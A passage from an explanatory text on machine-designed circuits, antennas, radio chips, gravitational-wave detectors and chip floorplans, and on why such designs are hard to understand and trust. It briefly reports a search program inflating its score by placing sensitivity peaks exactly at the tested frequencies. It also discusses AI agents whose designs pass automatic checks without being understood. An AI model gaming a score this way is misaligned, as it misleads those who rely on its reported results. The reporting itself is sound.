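Thompson and Layzell found another clue in the circuit's ancestors. After each pulse, the output of the first circuit in the run to respond to frequency oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, although the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had changed only details such as where a cell took an input that it did not use.

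Part A of the final circuit behaves similarly. When a pulse ends, A begins to oscillate in one of two ways, and B and C convert the difference during the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this conversion in simulation. It depends on precise delays in the signals from A to the other parts. These delays also explained how cells with no path to the output could affect it. All of these cells were on or next to the signals' routes, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells on the chip.

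Thompson and Layzell still had to explain how part A retains a trace of the pulse's length while every gate is static. They ruled out circulating signals, heating of the chip by its own activity, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. Their best guess was that a stray capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

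The partial explanation was still useful. A circuit with feedback can work normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, possibly for good, without any outside cause. Tests lasting a few seconds would not reveal such a fault. But Thompson and Layzell knew that each high half-cycle of the input returns all the gates to the same fixed state, at least 1,000 times a second with these tones. An abnormal oscillation would have almost no time to develop before the next reset, so they judged a long-term fault of this kind highly unlikely. They reached that conclusion without identifying the timing mechanism, but they would need to identify it to calculate how the circuit will respond to ageing or to a new chip, since both could alter the mechanism.

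### Whether a robust circuit is easier to analyze

To reduce the dependence on one chip, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Gordon and Bentley describe a later run in which he further evolved the final population from the tone experiment on five chips kept at the limits of the permitted conditions. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

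*Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) describes the most informative successor. According to Gordon and Bentley, this search again tested candidates under a range of conditions, but also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which a circuit could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock. A digital simulation of the circuit behaved exactly like the real one, although nothing in the set-up had required it to work digitally.

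In that respect the robust circuit was much easier to analyze. Every attempt to simulate the first circuit had failed, and probing it sometimes stopped it from working. With an accurate simulation, an analyst can inspect any signal without disturbing the circuit, and can explain its behaviour without assuming an unknown physical effect. Demanding robustness plausibly helps because stray capacitances differ between chips and change with temperature, so a circuit that relies on them tends to score badly when tested under many conditions. Manufacturers design chips so that their digital behaviour stays the same.

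The circuit also had a clock for the first time, so the experiment does not show that robustness alone made the difference. The design was still unconventional. The simulation showed many transient signals, the brief changes that occur before gates settle, which designers of clocked circuits normally wait out. Thompson hypothesized that the search had found a circuit that obeys the rules of digital logic but lies outside the range of digital designs that people would consider. Engineers could predict how such a circuit behaves by simulating it and still be unable to say why it has that structure, or which part to change for a new task.

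### An antenna accepted on its test results

Engineers have accepted some artifacts with less explanation than Thompson and Layzell wanted. NASA's Space Technology 5 mission consisted of three small satellites that each needed a small radio antenna. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* gives their launch date as March 22, 2006. The contractor designed a quadrifilar helix by hand, which has four wires wound in a spiral. For comparison, Lohn, Hornby and colleagues built the best antenna from each of two evolutionary searches, one that described an antenna's shape as a set of building instructions and one that described it as a list of numbers. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that both evolved antennas outperformed the contractor's.

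A new orbit for the satellites then changed what the antenna had to do. The team adjusted the searches, mainly the scoring, and ran them again, without having to work out which bend in the wire to alter. According to Tech Briefs, they designed two new antennas and built and tested prototypes within a month. NASA approved one for the mission, and it became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

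The antenna was a wire with irregular bends that an engineer would be unlikely to draw, but tests could justify trusting it much more easily than Thompson's circuit. Engineers can simulate how a metal shape will radiate and check the result by measuring a prototype, as they do with the oddly shaped radio chips that AI systems now design. A wire antenna also has no feedback loops or stored state, so past signals cannot alter how it responds to the next one. A copy with the same shape and material should perform much like the prototype. With Thompson's circuit, simulation failed, feedback meant that past signals might affect its response, and the same configuration bits behaved differently on another chip.

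## Radio chips and gravitational-wave detectors computed from their required behaviour

NASA's evolved antenna is an early example of inverse design, in which engineers specify how a structure must behave and a computer finds a structure that behaves that way. Electrical engineers now use inverse design for the metal structures inside radio chips, and physicists have used it to plan gravitational-wave detectors. A radio engineer can fabricate and measure a chip before relying on it, even if nobody knows how it works. A gravitational-wave detector takes decades to build, so its designers have a stronger reason to find out why a computed design should work.

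### Patterns of metal on a chip

Besides transistors, a radio chip contains passive structures, which are shaped pieces of metal that filter signals, combine them, or match one part of the circuit to the next. Matching is necessary because every part has an impedance, the ratio of voltage to current at a given frequency, and a signal partly bounces back where unequal impedances meet. Engineers traditionally pick a known arrangement of inductors, capacitors and transmission lines and adjust its dimensions.

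Inverse design starts from a grid of tiles, each either metal or empty. An 18 by 18 grid allows 2^324 patterns, or about 10^97. An accurate simulation of the electromagnetic field takes too long to repeat for every candidate in a large search. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), by Karahan, Liu and Sengupta of Princeton University, therefore uses a neural network to predict each pattern's behaviour. For each frequency, the network estimates how much of a signal entering one port comes out of every other port, and how much is reflected. A search program, often a genetic one like Thompson's, can then score candidates quickly. Engineers check the best candidate with a full simulation, fabricate it and measure the result.

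The Princeton group used this method to design the output matching network of an amplifier. The amplifier worked from 30 to 94 GHz, delivered 47 to 89 milliwatts, and converted 16 to 24.7 percent of its supply power into added radio power. *45–100-GHz UWB and W-Band High-Efficiency SiGe Power Amplifiers* describes a broadband amplifier, built from conventional parts, that delivers 100 milliwatts with a peak efficiency of 17.3 percent. The inverse-designed amplifier has a higher peak efficiency and covers a wider range relative to its lowest frequency, but delivers less power. The two were made with different manufacturing processes, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to the metal pattern.

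In December 2024, Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues from Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a more general version of the method in *Nature Communications*, covering multi-port structures and frequencies approaching a terahertz. Other groups use the same approach at lower frequencies. In *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026), Zhou, Chang and colleagues measured peak efficiencies of 51 to 63 percent between 1.9 and 2.5 GHz. They count efficiency differently from the Princeton group, so the figures are not comparable. In their amplifier, a single metal pattern combines the transistors' power, matches impedances, corrects the signals' phases and adjusts the load on each transistor. The design is compact, but an engineer who wants to change one function may not find a separate part to change.

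### What the designers could not explain

In Princeton's announcement of the 2024 work, Sengupta said that humans "cannot really understand" the structures. This remark is an expert's impression, since the group had measured the chips' performance but had not tested what engineers could predict or repair. The announcement also warned of pitfalls that human designers still have to correct. A search can end without meeting its specification, for instance because the best pattern it found wastes too much power. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, explain that engineers have no established way to find out why this happens, or why a chip behaves differently after fabrication.

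Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California (USC), and his professor, Hossein Hashemi, have since extended inverse design to as many as seven stacked layers of metal without using a neural network (Gruet, 2026, *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*). Their program starts from a simple shape that people can read, such as a spiral, and adds or removes metal at random. It runs a full simulation after each change and keeps the change only if performance improves. The result looks like a QR code. A commercial foundry made the chips using its standard process, and one power amplifier exceeded 30 percent efficiency. According to Hashemi, a design cycle that takes an expert team six months to a year can shrink to two weeks or less.

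Chenna says that he and Hashemi have no explanation for why the shapes work. Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, says he cannot explain why they outperform his own designs. But neither reports an investigation as long as Thompson and Layzell's, so it is unclear whether the shapes are inherently hard to explain or people have not studied them for long enough.

Chenna rules out neural networks for these designs because one component can have 10^324 possible layouts, and he calculates that generating enough training data would take decades. In *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion*, Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model that proposes two-layer layouts in seconds, so the obstacle is smaller than he suggests, at least for two layers. Their layouts are for circuit boards 8 millimeters wide and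 frequencies up to 20 GHz, and the reported accuracy comes from a second neural network's predictions, which are weaker evidence than measurements of a fabricated chip.

### Reading a pattern as a circuit

Zhou and Sengupta tested whether a language model could explain single-layer patterns. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 each pattern as text, together with a table of how some simple metal shapes behave, but no calculator or simulator. The model had to describe an equivalent circuit, an arrangement of familiar parts that behaves like the pattern, and use it to predict the pattern's response. Of the 22 patterns, eight were matching networks from a genetic search, five were random, and nine were lines or loops drawn by hand.

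The model traced the connections correctly in every pattern, except that it overlooked one isolated tile. Its numerical predictions were less accurate. Zhou and Sengupta measured the error in the predicted reflection at one port on a scale where 0 is perfect. The average error was 0.30 for the matching networks, compared with 0.76 for guessing the same standard impedance every time. Most of the error came from the equivalent circuits rather than the arithmetic, and the predicted features tended to be about 16 percent too low in frequency. The model was also poor at recognizing a network's purpose, naming the intended operating frequency to within 15 percent for only three of the eight.

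Its error on the random patterns was only 0.15. No designer or search had given these patterns a purpose, yet they could still be broken down into familiar electrical parts. A flat piece of metal has no unidentified physical effect like the one in Thompson's circuit, so people probably find the patterns hard to understand because so many pieces interact.

Zhou and Sengupta then asked the model to repair seven matching networks that had failed their specifications. It could change at most twelve tiles and see the results of five simulations. All seven networks improved, and five met their specifications. In one network, the model identified a large piece of metal as a capacitor plate connected only to ground. It changed two tiles to disconnect the plate from ground and connect it to the signal path. In simulation, the share of power lost fell from about 17 percent to 10 percent, close to the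 9 percent the model had predicted. Repairs took the model a median of 19 minutes and cost about $3.60 each.

The repairs were all simulated, and Zhou and Sengupta did not compare them with an ordinary search allowed the same number of simulations and changes. Such a search might also have repaired some of the networks. The study also does not show that people would understand the patterns better with the model's help. An engineer can check an equivalent circuit but may still learn nothing from it, as with the explanations in the trial with circuit faults.

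Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics*, studied inverse-designed optical devices that separate light of two wavelengths. They mapped how much each pixel contributes to a device's predicted performance. The most influential pixels formed sharply curved edges and meaningful parts, such as the hub where the light divides. An engineer can use such a map to find where a manufacturing error would do the most damage, but not to learn how the parts work together.

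### Restricting the parts a search may use

Engineers could also limit the search to recognizable parts from the start. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* describes a search over circuit configurations built into surfaces that filter or absorb radio waves. The team fabricated three such surfaces, and the search raised the relative bandwidth of one filter to 54 percent. An engineer can at least name the elements of these designs. Measuring how much the restriction reduces performance would also require an unrestricted search for the same filter, with the same materials and computing time. None of the radio studies above includes that comparison, so the size of any reduction is still unknown.

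In optics, computed limits can show how much performance could be lost, at most, by requiring an understandable design, even when the best design is unknown. *Bounds as blueprints* (2025) discusses such limits, which no optical structure can exceed. If the limit for a device is 100 and a structure made of recognizable parts scores 90, using those parts loses at most 10 percent of the best achievable performance, and less if no structure can reach the limit. If the structure scores only 40, the result is less informative, because the limit may be far above anything achievable. The paper's main idea is to use the limits as a starting point for designing structures. Earlier attempts had covered only small problems, and their designs did no better than the best existing ones.

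### A detector with thousands of possible layouts

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects ripples in space by sending laser light along two perpendicular four-kilometer arms. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for layouts more sensitive than Voyager, a planned successor to the current detectors.

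Ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million layouts, each with its own adjustable distances and reflectivities. Krenn and colleagues searched without testing layouts one by one, by simulating a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all light through is the same as no mirror, so the program could add or remove parts by gradually changing numbers such as reflectivity. The smallest grid, three cells by three, had up to 187 of these numbers.

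The search program, Urania, ran 1,000 optimisations in parallel and used about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 171 years on one processor. It scored designs higher for sensitivity and lower for excessive laser power. The team had to calculate sensitivity at 100 frequencies because, with fewer, the program inflated the scores by placing very narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at the tested frequencies.

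For a fair comparison, Krenn and colleagues first adjusted more than 50 parameters of the Voyager design to suit each target. Any remaining advantage should therefore come from the new layout. They found more than 50 layouts that outperformed the adjusted design. The largest improvements at any frequency were:

| Target | Frequency range | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
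| Black hole mergers in the early universe | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

Average gains were smaller. The supernova design was 1.6 times as sensitive across its range, and the neutron star merger design was 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector 4.1 times as sensitive can detect signals from 4.1 times as far away, and so covers a volume about 69 times as large. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a later account by Adhikari's group, gives a factor of about 50.

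All these gains come from simulations. Caltech Experimental Gravity says that the score does not yet include several sources of noise, such as mirror misalignment and movement in the mirrors' suspensions, and that including more noise could change which layouts are best. Some beam splitters would also need reflectivities accurate to about 0.1 percent. Adhikari's estimate for the existing detectors is more modest. He says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that LIGO would have been 10 or 15 percent more sensitive all along if the search's ideas had been available during construction.

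### How physicists made sense of the designs

Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first outputs were "just a mess", with no symmetry and far too many parts. Krenn and colleagues simplified them in stages. A program tried making each mirror or beam splitter fully transparent or fully reflective, and kept the change if it had little effect on sensitivity. It also removed unnecessary spaces between parts. Thompson had used much the same method to find the essential cells of his circuit.

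The physicists then made changes that required more knowledge. Where part of the layout carried light but almost no signal, they replaced it with a laser of the same intensity and phase. They also shortened long cavities, which are pairs of mirrors that reflect light back and forth, and made the mirrors more reflective to compensate. Finally, they optimised the simplified design again.

Simplification can greatly reduce performance. The team deliberately gave up a factor of two in sensitivity to get a simpler version of the design for neutron star mergers. That is a price of 50 percent, as defined earlier, or 87.5 percent if the score is the volume of space the detector can observe. If the loss is even across the frequency range, the simpler design would still be about twice as sensitive as the adjusted Voyager design. The team gave up some of that sensitivity to make the detector easier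 to build, so the whole 50 percent should not be attributed to comprehensibility. Caltech Experimental Gravity says that the simplified designs generally keep most of the improvement.

Once the designs were simple enough, the physicists could identify the function of each part. In the general-purpose design, light enters the two arms from separate 36-watt lasers, whereas Voyager splits the beam of one 152-watt laser. A further three-kilometer path filters the light before it reaches the detector. Quanta Magazine reports that this puzzled Adhikari's team for months, until they realized that the design probably used a method for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

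The noise reduction relies on light pressure. Brighter light pushes a mirror slightly further, which changes the distance the light travels and therefore its phase. This links random fluctuations in brightness to fluctuations in phase, and a suitable filter can make the two partly cancel. In the supernova design, light pressure on mirrors weighing ten grams also amplifies the signal about a thousandfold but increases the noise only slightly. Krenn and colleagues confirmed the role of light pressure by simulating mirrors of infinite mass, which light cannot move.

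Knowing how the designs work helped the physicists improve them. Two separate lasers are hard to keep in step, so the physicists proposed splitting one laser's beam and steering it into both arms, which makes the layout resemble a known type of interferometer. They also found that the simplified designs had too much thermal noise, because some cavities were so short that the light fell on only a small spot on each mirror. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimeters to 5 meters and optimised again. A human designer could have found the excess noise by calculation without understanding the whole layout, but would have needed to know its cause to choose that repair.

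Krenn and colleagues explain three designs in detail and have published the others, which make up most of the collection, for physicists to study. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, describes many of the techniques as still "completely alien" to the researchers. According to Krenn, developing and running the search took roughly two years, so the months spent interpreting a few designs added substantially to the project.

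### One program for a whole family of experiments

Krenn's group had faced the same problem with smaller experiments in quantum optics. Scientific American reports that they needed days or weeks to understand the output of MELVIN, an early search program, but understood the output of its successor, THESEUS, almost immediately. When they understood one of MELVIN's experiments, they could generalize it at once. A later program proposed a simpler way to entangle (link the quantum states of) particles that have never met. Krenn first thought the design must be wrong. A separate mathematical analysis confirmed that the design was sound, and in December 2024 a team in China built the experiment successfully, according to Quanta Magazine.

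Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, automated the step from one experiment to a general rule. They illustrate the idea with polygons. A program can draw any regular polygon by repeating two instructions N times: draw a line, then turn left by 360/N degrees. The program therefore covers polygons that nobody has drawn yet, whereas a drawing of a heptagon covers only that one shape.

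Their targets were families of entangled states of photons, the particles of light. In one well-known family, a measurement finds either all the photons in mode 0 or all of them in mode 1, where the modes can be two directions of polarization. The family has versions for four photons, six, eight, and so on. The language model received the first three versions and had to write a Python program to produce the experimental layout for any version in the family. Each line of the program places sources of photon pairs where certain light paths cross.

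Calculating what a given program produces is easier than finding a program for a given family. Arlt and colleagues therefore generated 56 million random programs, calculated the first three states for each, and trained the model to work backwards from the states to the program. They then used the model to propose programs for 20 families of interest to physicists, with four hours of computing per family, and tested the proposals on the first five versions.

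For six families, the best program was correct for all five versions. Physicists already knew general rules for four of these families, but the rules for the other two were new. One of the new rules produces a photon version of a state seen in experiments with atoms, in which no two neighboring atoms are excited at once. In the layouts from both new rules, the same building block repeats each time the number of photons grows. The programs express this repetition as a loop, so a physicist can see how the next layout will differ from the last.

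A rule like this can be more useful than the best design for a single case, partly because search time rises so steeply with size. Suppose a search takes one hour for four photons and ten times longer for every two photons added. The search for twelve photons would then take 10,000 hours, while a correct general program gives the layout almost immediately. A rule can also be tested on cases that weren't used to find it. Every program that was correct for the fourth version was also correct for the fifth. This doesn't prove that the programs work for all sizes, but a short program is a good starting point for a proof.

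Readable programs can still be wrong. For another six families, the best program matched the three versions given to the model but produced the wrong states for later ones, because more than one pattern can fit the same three versions. In one of these families, the layouts also contained crystals that contributed nothing to the result. For the remaining eight families, no program matched even the first three versions.

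The six general programs produced the target states perfectly, so there was no loss of accuracy. Arlt and colleagues did not test whether a separate search for each size could find layouts with fewer parts. Where the model found no rule, someone who required one would have no design for the larger sizes, even if a search could still find layouts for the small ones. FunSearch, which looks for readable programs that solve mathematical problems, also depends on a good solution having a short description.

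## Automated chip floorplanning

Search programs also lay out digital chips, such as the processors in computers. In a radio chip, the shape of the metal determines what the chip does to a signal. Moving a memory block on a digital chip affects the chip's speed and power use but not the results of its calculations, so engineers can check its logic separately from its layout. It has been harder to judge how good an unfamiliar layout is, and researchers have argued for years about the layouts from Google's AlphaChip.

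### Why engineers prefer regular floorplans

A large chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as computing units and memory controllers. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made parts (mostly memories), and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. Floorplanning means deciding where the macros go. Software then places the standard cells in the remaining space and routes the wires. A poor floorplan makes the wires long, which delays signals and wastes power, or forces more wires through one area than can fit.

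Software is good at placing standard cells but less reliable with macros. Groeneveld (2021), in *From Hard-Coded Heuristics to ML-Driven Optimization*, explains that standard cells have similar sizes, so a small change to their placement has a small effect. Macros differ widely in size and shape, so most changes have a big effect. He adds that human experts often still produce better macro layouts. Their work is slow, because commercial design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one floorplan, and they may revise a floorplan for months.

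According to *Hier-RTLMP* (2023), human designers group memories by function, follow the flow of data through the block, and place the memories in each group side by side like tiles. Such groups make it easier to lay out the power supply. Their regularity should also help with changes late in a project. If one memory has to be enlarged, an engineer who knows why each group is where it is can tell which neighbors have to move. The measurements in the AlphaChip dispute cover only finished layouts, so they omit this benefit.

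### How AlphaChip places macros

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, describe the system that Google later named AlphaChip. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Each trial has four steps:

1. The program divides the block's area into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average, and groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters.
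2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, largest first. It receives a description of the connections and the partial layout, and gives each grid position a probability. The program rules out positions where macros would overlap or an area would become too full.
3. Once all the macros are in place, the program positions the clusters by treating their connections as springs that pull connected parts together.
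4. The program calculates the reward and adjusts the network to make choices that led to high rewards more likely.

The network receives no reward until the last macro is in place. The reward is then

reward = −(wire length) − 0.01 × (congestion) − 0.01 × (density)

The program estimates wire length by drawing the smallest rectangle around each set of connected points and adding its width and height. For points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8. Congestion measures how much of the wiring space the wires would use in the most crowded tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly the parts are packed.

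Training uses these estimates instead of the measurements engineers care about because it needs tens of thousands of trials, and commercial software is too slow to evaluate them all. The reward does not include timing or power directly. Keeping related memories in neat groups also doesn't raise the reward unless it improves one of the three estimates.

For the published results, the network first trained on 20 blocks for 48 hours, then spent up to six hours on each new block.

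### Google's results and the look of the layouts

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip with Google's own engineers on five blocks of a TPU, the company's AI processor. AlphaChip's layouts had shorter wires on three blocks and used less power on three. In its best result, it reduced wire length by 6 percent and power by 12 percent. The worst delay beyond the permitted time was smaller on all five blocks, but the total of these delays was larger on three. The researchers describe the layouts as superior or comparable to human ones and say the engineers had needed months.

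Google later used the system in production. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, count 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive TPU generations, and 7 in a general-purpose processor.

In the 2021 paper's comparison of a human layout and an AlphaChip layout, AlphaChip's macros form a ring around the standard cells, which the team says shortens the wires. Google blurred the images to protect its designs, so outsiders cannot compare the details. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) say that the ring agrees with the intuitions of layout experts, and that the macros become "more regularized" as the network trains on a particular block.

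An engineer can see where everything is in such a layout but may not know why a given memory is in one corner and not another. The team's partial explanation is that the network tends to place macros near each other when the same data passes through them, perhaps because it represents connected parts in similar ways. An engineer cannot tell from this general tendency which macros can move safely. Goldie and colleagues recall that it took a long time to earn the TPU engineers' trust, even after AlphaChip's layouts measured better than those of human experts.

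### Critics and replies

In a 2023 conference paper, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's method on public designs. Commercial software outperformed it, and so did simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that moves and swaps macros at random. Annealing keeps the changes that improve the score and, early in the run, also keeps some that make it worse, to avoid getting stuck. Google, by contrast, had reported that annealing produced 14.4 percent longer wires than AlphaChip despite running three times as long.

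Igor Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) combines these results with those of an unpublished study from inside Google. Markov objects that Google tested only five secret blocks, said little about the human designers it compared AlphaChip with, and left the practice time out of the "six hours". He also considers placing macros one by one on a coarse grid a handicap, because it spreads small macros apart. On one public test design, the wires measured 44.1 units with Google's method and 27.5 with RePlAce, an academic placement program.

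Goldie and colleagues reply that the San Diego team did not run the method as published. They say that testing the system without practice was like judging a Go program that had never seen a game. They also point out that Markov is a co-author of the unpublished study and works for a company that sells competing software. Kahng helped develop RePlAce, one of the programs that Google says its method outperformed. Markov repeats allegations of misconduct from a lawsuit, and Goldie and colleagues deny them. *Nature* investigated the 2021 paper, which it had published, and in September 2024 issued an addendum that, according to Google, upheld the work.

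In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), the San Diego team answered the technical objections. A journal accepted a revised version in December 2025.

| Google's objection to the first study | Change in the update |
|---|---|
| The network had no practice on other blocks | The team started from a network that Google had trained on 20 blocks and released |
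| Only 26 processes collected experience, compared with Google's 512 | 256 processes, with longer running times |
| Training stopped too early | Twice as many rounds of training as Google's guide suggests |
| The manufacturing technologies were old (45 and 12 nanometers) | Added designs for 7 nanometers |

The update covers three designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. Annealing scored better than AlphaChip on AlphaChip's own measure in six of the nine tests and produced shorter final wires in seven. AlphaChip had a smaller total delay beyond the permitted time in more than half of the tests, but it used much more processor time. For one design, AlphaChip used the equivalent of 21,507 processor-hours, annealing 896, and the commercial program fewer than 3.

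One result supports Google's argument that practice helps. On a 532-macro version of a public design, training from scratch failed, but Google's practiced network produced a usable layout. Annealing still produced wires 12 percent shorter than the network's, and took about 10 hours instead of 189.

### Why more benchmarks may not settle it

Google's strongest evidence for AlphaChip comes from a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks. For each block, the responsible engineer ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by human experts. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1. Outsiders cannot repeat this test because the blocks are secret and the software licences forbid publishing such comparisons.

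The San Diego results are more open, but Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for files needed to repeat the first study and did not get them. They also doubt that public designs resemble Google's. The update's 7-nanometer tests only partly address this doubt, because their timing results come from an academic model of the technology. The public file for Google's own test design also lacks the data needed to calculate timing. AlphaChip may therefore work better on TPU blocks than on public designs.

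Patrick Madden, a chip-design researcher at Binghamton University, told Communications of the ACM that every company has secrets, so the field relies on public benchmarks that anyone can run. The magazine asked Google for benchmark results for AlphaChip but did not receive any. Goldie and colleagues say they have published results on public designs, including the open-source processor Ariane.

Nobody can explain the advantage of a particular AlphaChip layout well enough for a critic to check the explanation, so both sides have to argue from scores. If an engineer claimed that a layout was faster because two memories that exchange data were adjacent, a critic could move them apart and rerun the timing analysis to see whether the advantage disappeared, without repeating weeks of training. Critics cannot check an average score this way when the blocks are secret.

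Explanations would not replace benchmarks entirely. Markov notes that even with established methods, engineers cannot predict timing accurately until the detailed placement and wiring are done. Annealing also produces layouts without explanations, which means that much of the dispute is about how two kinds of unexplained design compare.

The choice of score adds to the difficulty. Cheng and colleagues checked whether better rewards went with better final measurements in 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane that all had good rewards. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the layouts in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and 0.05 for the worst delay. At 0.05, the layout with the better reward also has the smaller worst delay in only about 53 percent of pairs.

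Goldie and colleagues had criticized an earlier version of this check for covering one design in an old technology and leaving out layouts with poor rewards. They argue that training rewards are often only weakly related to the real goal, and that similar measures were correlated for another program, AutoDMP. The new check uses a 7-nanometer model but still covers only one design and leaves out layouts with poor rewards. Even so, repeated runs show that layouts with similarly good rewards can differ greatly in timing. In nine runs from scratch on Ariane, the quantity that AlphaChip tries to minimize varied by only about 3 percent, while the total delay beyond the permitted time varied almost sixfold, from 60 to 355 nanoseconds.

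### What a regular layout costs

The San Diego data also include layouts that human experts made in under 12 hours each. Of the seven layouts for the 7-nanometer version of Ariane, the human one had the best timing but ranked last on AlphaChip's measure. Its density and congestion values were both high. Tightly packed groups of macros probably raise the density value, so a search that uses this measure would tend to break them up even when doing so would not improve the finished chip.

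How much worse the human layout performs depends on the measure. On Ariane, its wires were 40 percent longer than those of the commercial program, which had the shortest, but its power consumption was only about 1 percent above the lowest. On the two larger designs, the human layouts had wires 5 to 12 percent longer than the commercial program's across the three technologies, but a smaller worst delay in five of the six tests. Cheng and colleagues did not test how well other engineers understood any of the layouts, so these figures show the effect of using a human design and only suggest the effect of requiring an understandable one.

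*Hier-RTLMP*, by Kahng and two colleagues, describes a program that imitates human practice more directly. It groups parts of the design into clusters, then places and shapes the clusters level by level, tiling related macros together. In tests on open-source and industrial designs, it achieved much better final timing than a 2021 commercial program in almost all cases. This is likely partly because the groups follow the flow of data, which keeps wires short between parts that exchange data. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from tidy groups, since the two programs also differ in other ways.

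Another approach adds regularity to the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024) describes MaskRegulate, which starts from a finished layout and moves one macro at a time. For each possible position, the program calculates how much the move would change the layout's regularity. The network receives these values before it chooses a position, and it gets a higher reward when regularity improves.

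Adjusting a finished layout gave better results than placing macros from scratch even without the regularity term, perhaps because the network has the positions of all the other macros. Regularity alone therefore doesn't explain the advantage over AlphaChip-style placement. To measure how much regularity worsens timing and power, one would compare the final designs from the same adjusting program with and without the regularity term. Regularity here describes the arrangement of macros on the chip, and a regular layout could still put a memory far from the logic that uses it.

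*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward from expert layouts instead of writing it by hand. It argues that simple rewards omit factors that good layouts depend on, such as power delivery and the clearance around macros. The paper favors learning the experts' criteria over copying their moves, because small copying errors accumulate over a long series of placements. A learned reward could capture preferences that engineers have never written down. It might also preserve habits that no longer serve a purpose, which engineers would find hard to notice if they couldn't read the reward.

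### Agents scored on function and efficiency

AI agents now write and revise chip designs at many stages besides floorplanning. Lee, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, New York University and Stanford warn in *Academia x Industry* (September 2026) that if the reward covers only correct function, power, performance and area, nothing requires an agent to follow patterns that people can interpret. They also see an advantage in this freedom, because an agent may find circuits that no engineer would have thought of.

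Software can already prove that two versions of a circuit behave identically, check whether signals arrive on time, and check whether a factory can make the layout. Developers can turn these results into rewards without asking people to grade examples, which matters because companies keep most good chip designs secret. Readability has no equally established test, but MaskRegulate shows that developers can at least reward one visible aspect of it.

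Lee and colleagues explain that reviewers normally check a design by tracing the reasons for it and comparing it with familiar designs. Neither method works well on a correct design that follows no recognizable pattern. They report that designers and students sometimes cannot explain why an AI-generated solution works. This is a bigger problem in hardware than in most software, because engineers cannot simply patch a chip after manufacture. Engineers also rely on unwritten knowledge, such as workarounds for power problems in a particular technology. An agent without this knowledge may produce a design that conflicts with it but still passes every automatic check.

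The paper presents professional judgment and does not measure how often reviewers miss faults in unfamiliar designs. It recommends more thorough checks, smaller steps that people can audit, and summaries that explain and justify the agent's decisions. A summary can look good without helping its readers, as happened in the circuit-fault experiment. A floorplan summary would be more useful if it included claims that engineers could test, such as which macros they can move without slowing the chip.

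## Algorithms discovered by machine

Engineers can replace an algorithm much more easily than a chip, and they can write the same algorithm in several forms. Between 2022 and 2025, Google DeepMind built four systems that search for algorithms, and the form of each result affected what people could do with it. AlphaTensor produced tables of coefficients, AlphaDev produced short programs in a processor's own instructions, and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve produced ordinary source code.

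### Tables of coefficients

AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply small matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 2 by 2 matrices uses eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven, one of which is (a₁₁ + a₂₂) × (b₁₁ + b₂₂). The whole method fits in a table with one row per multiplication. Each row lists how much of each entry of the two matrices goes into the product, and how much of the product goes into each entry of the answer.

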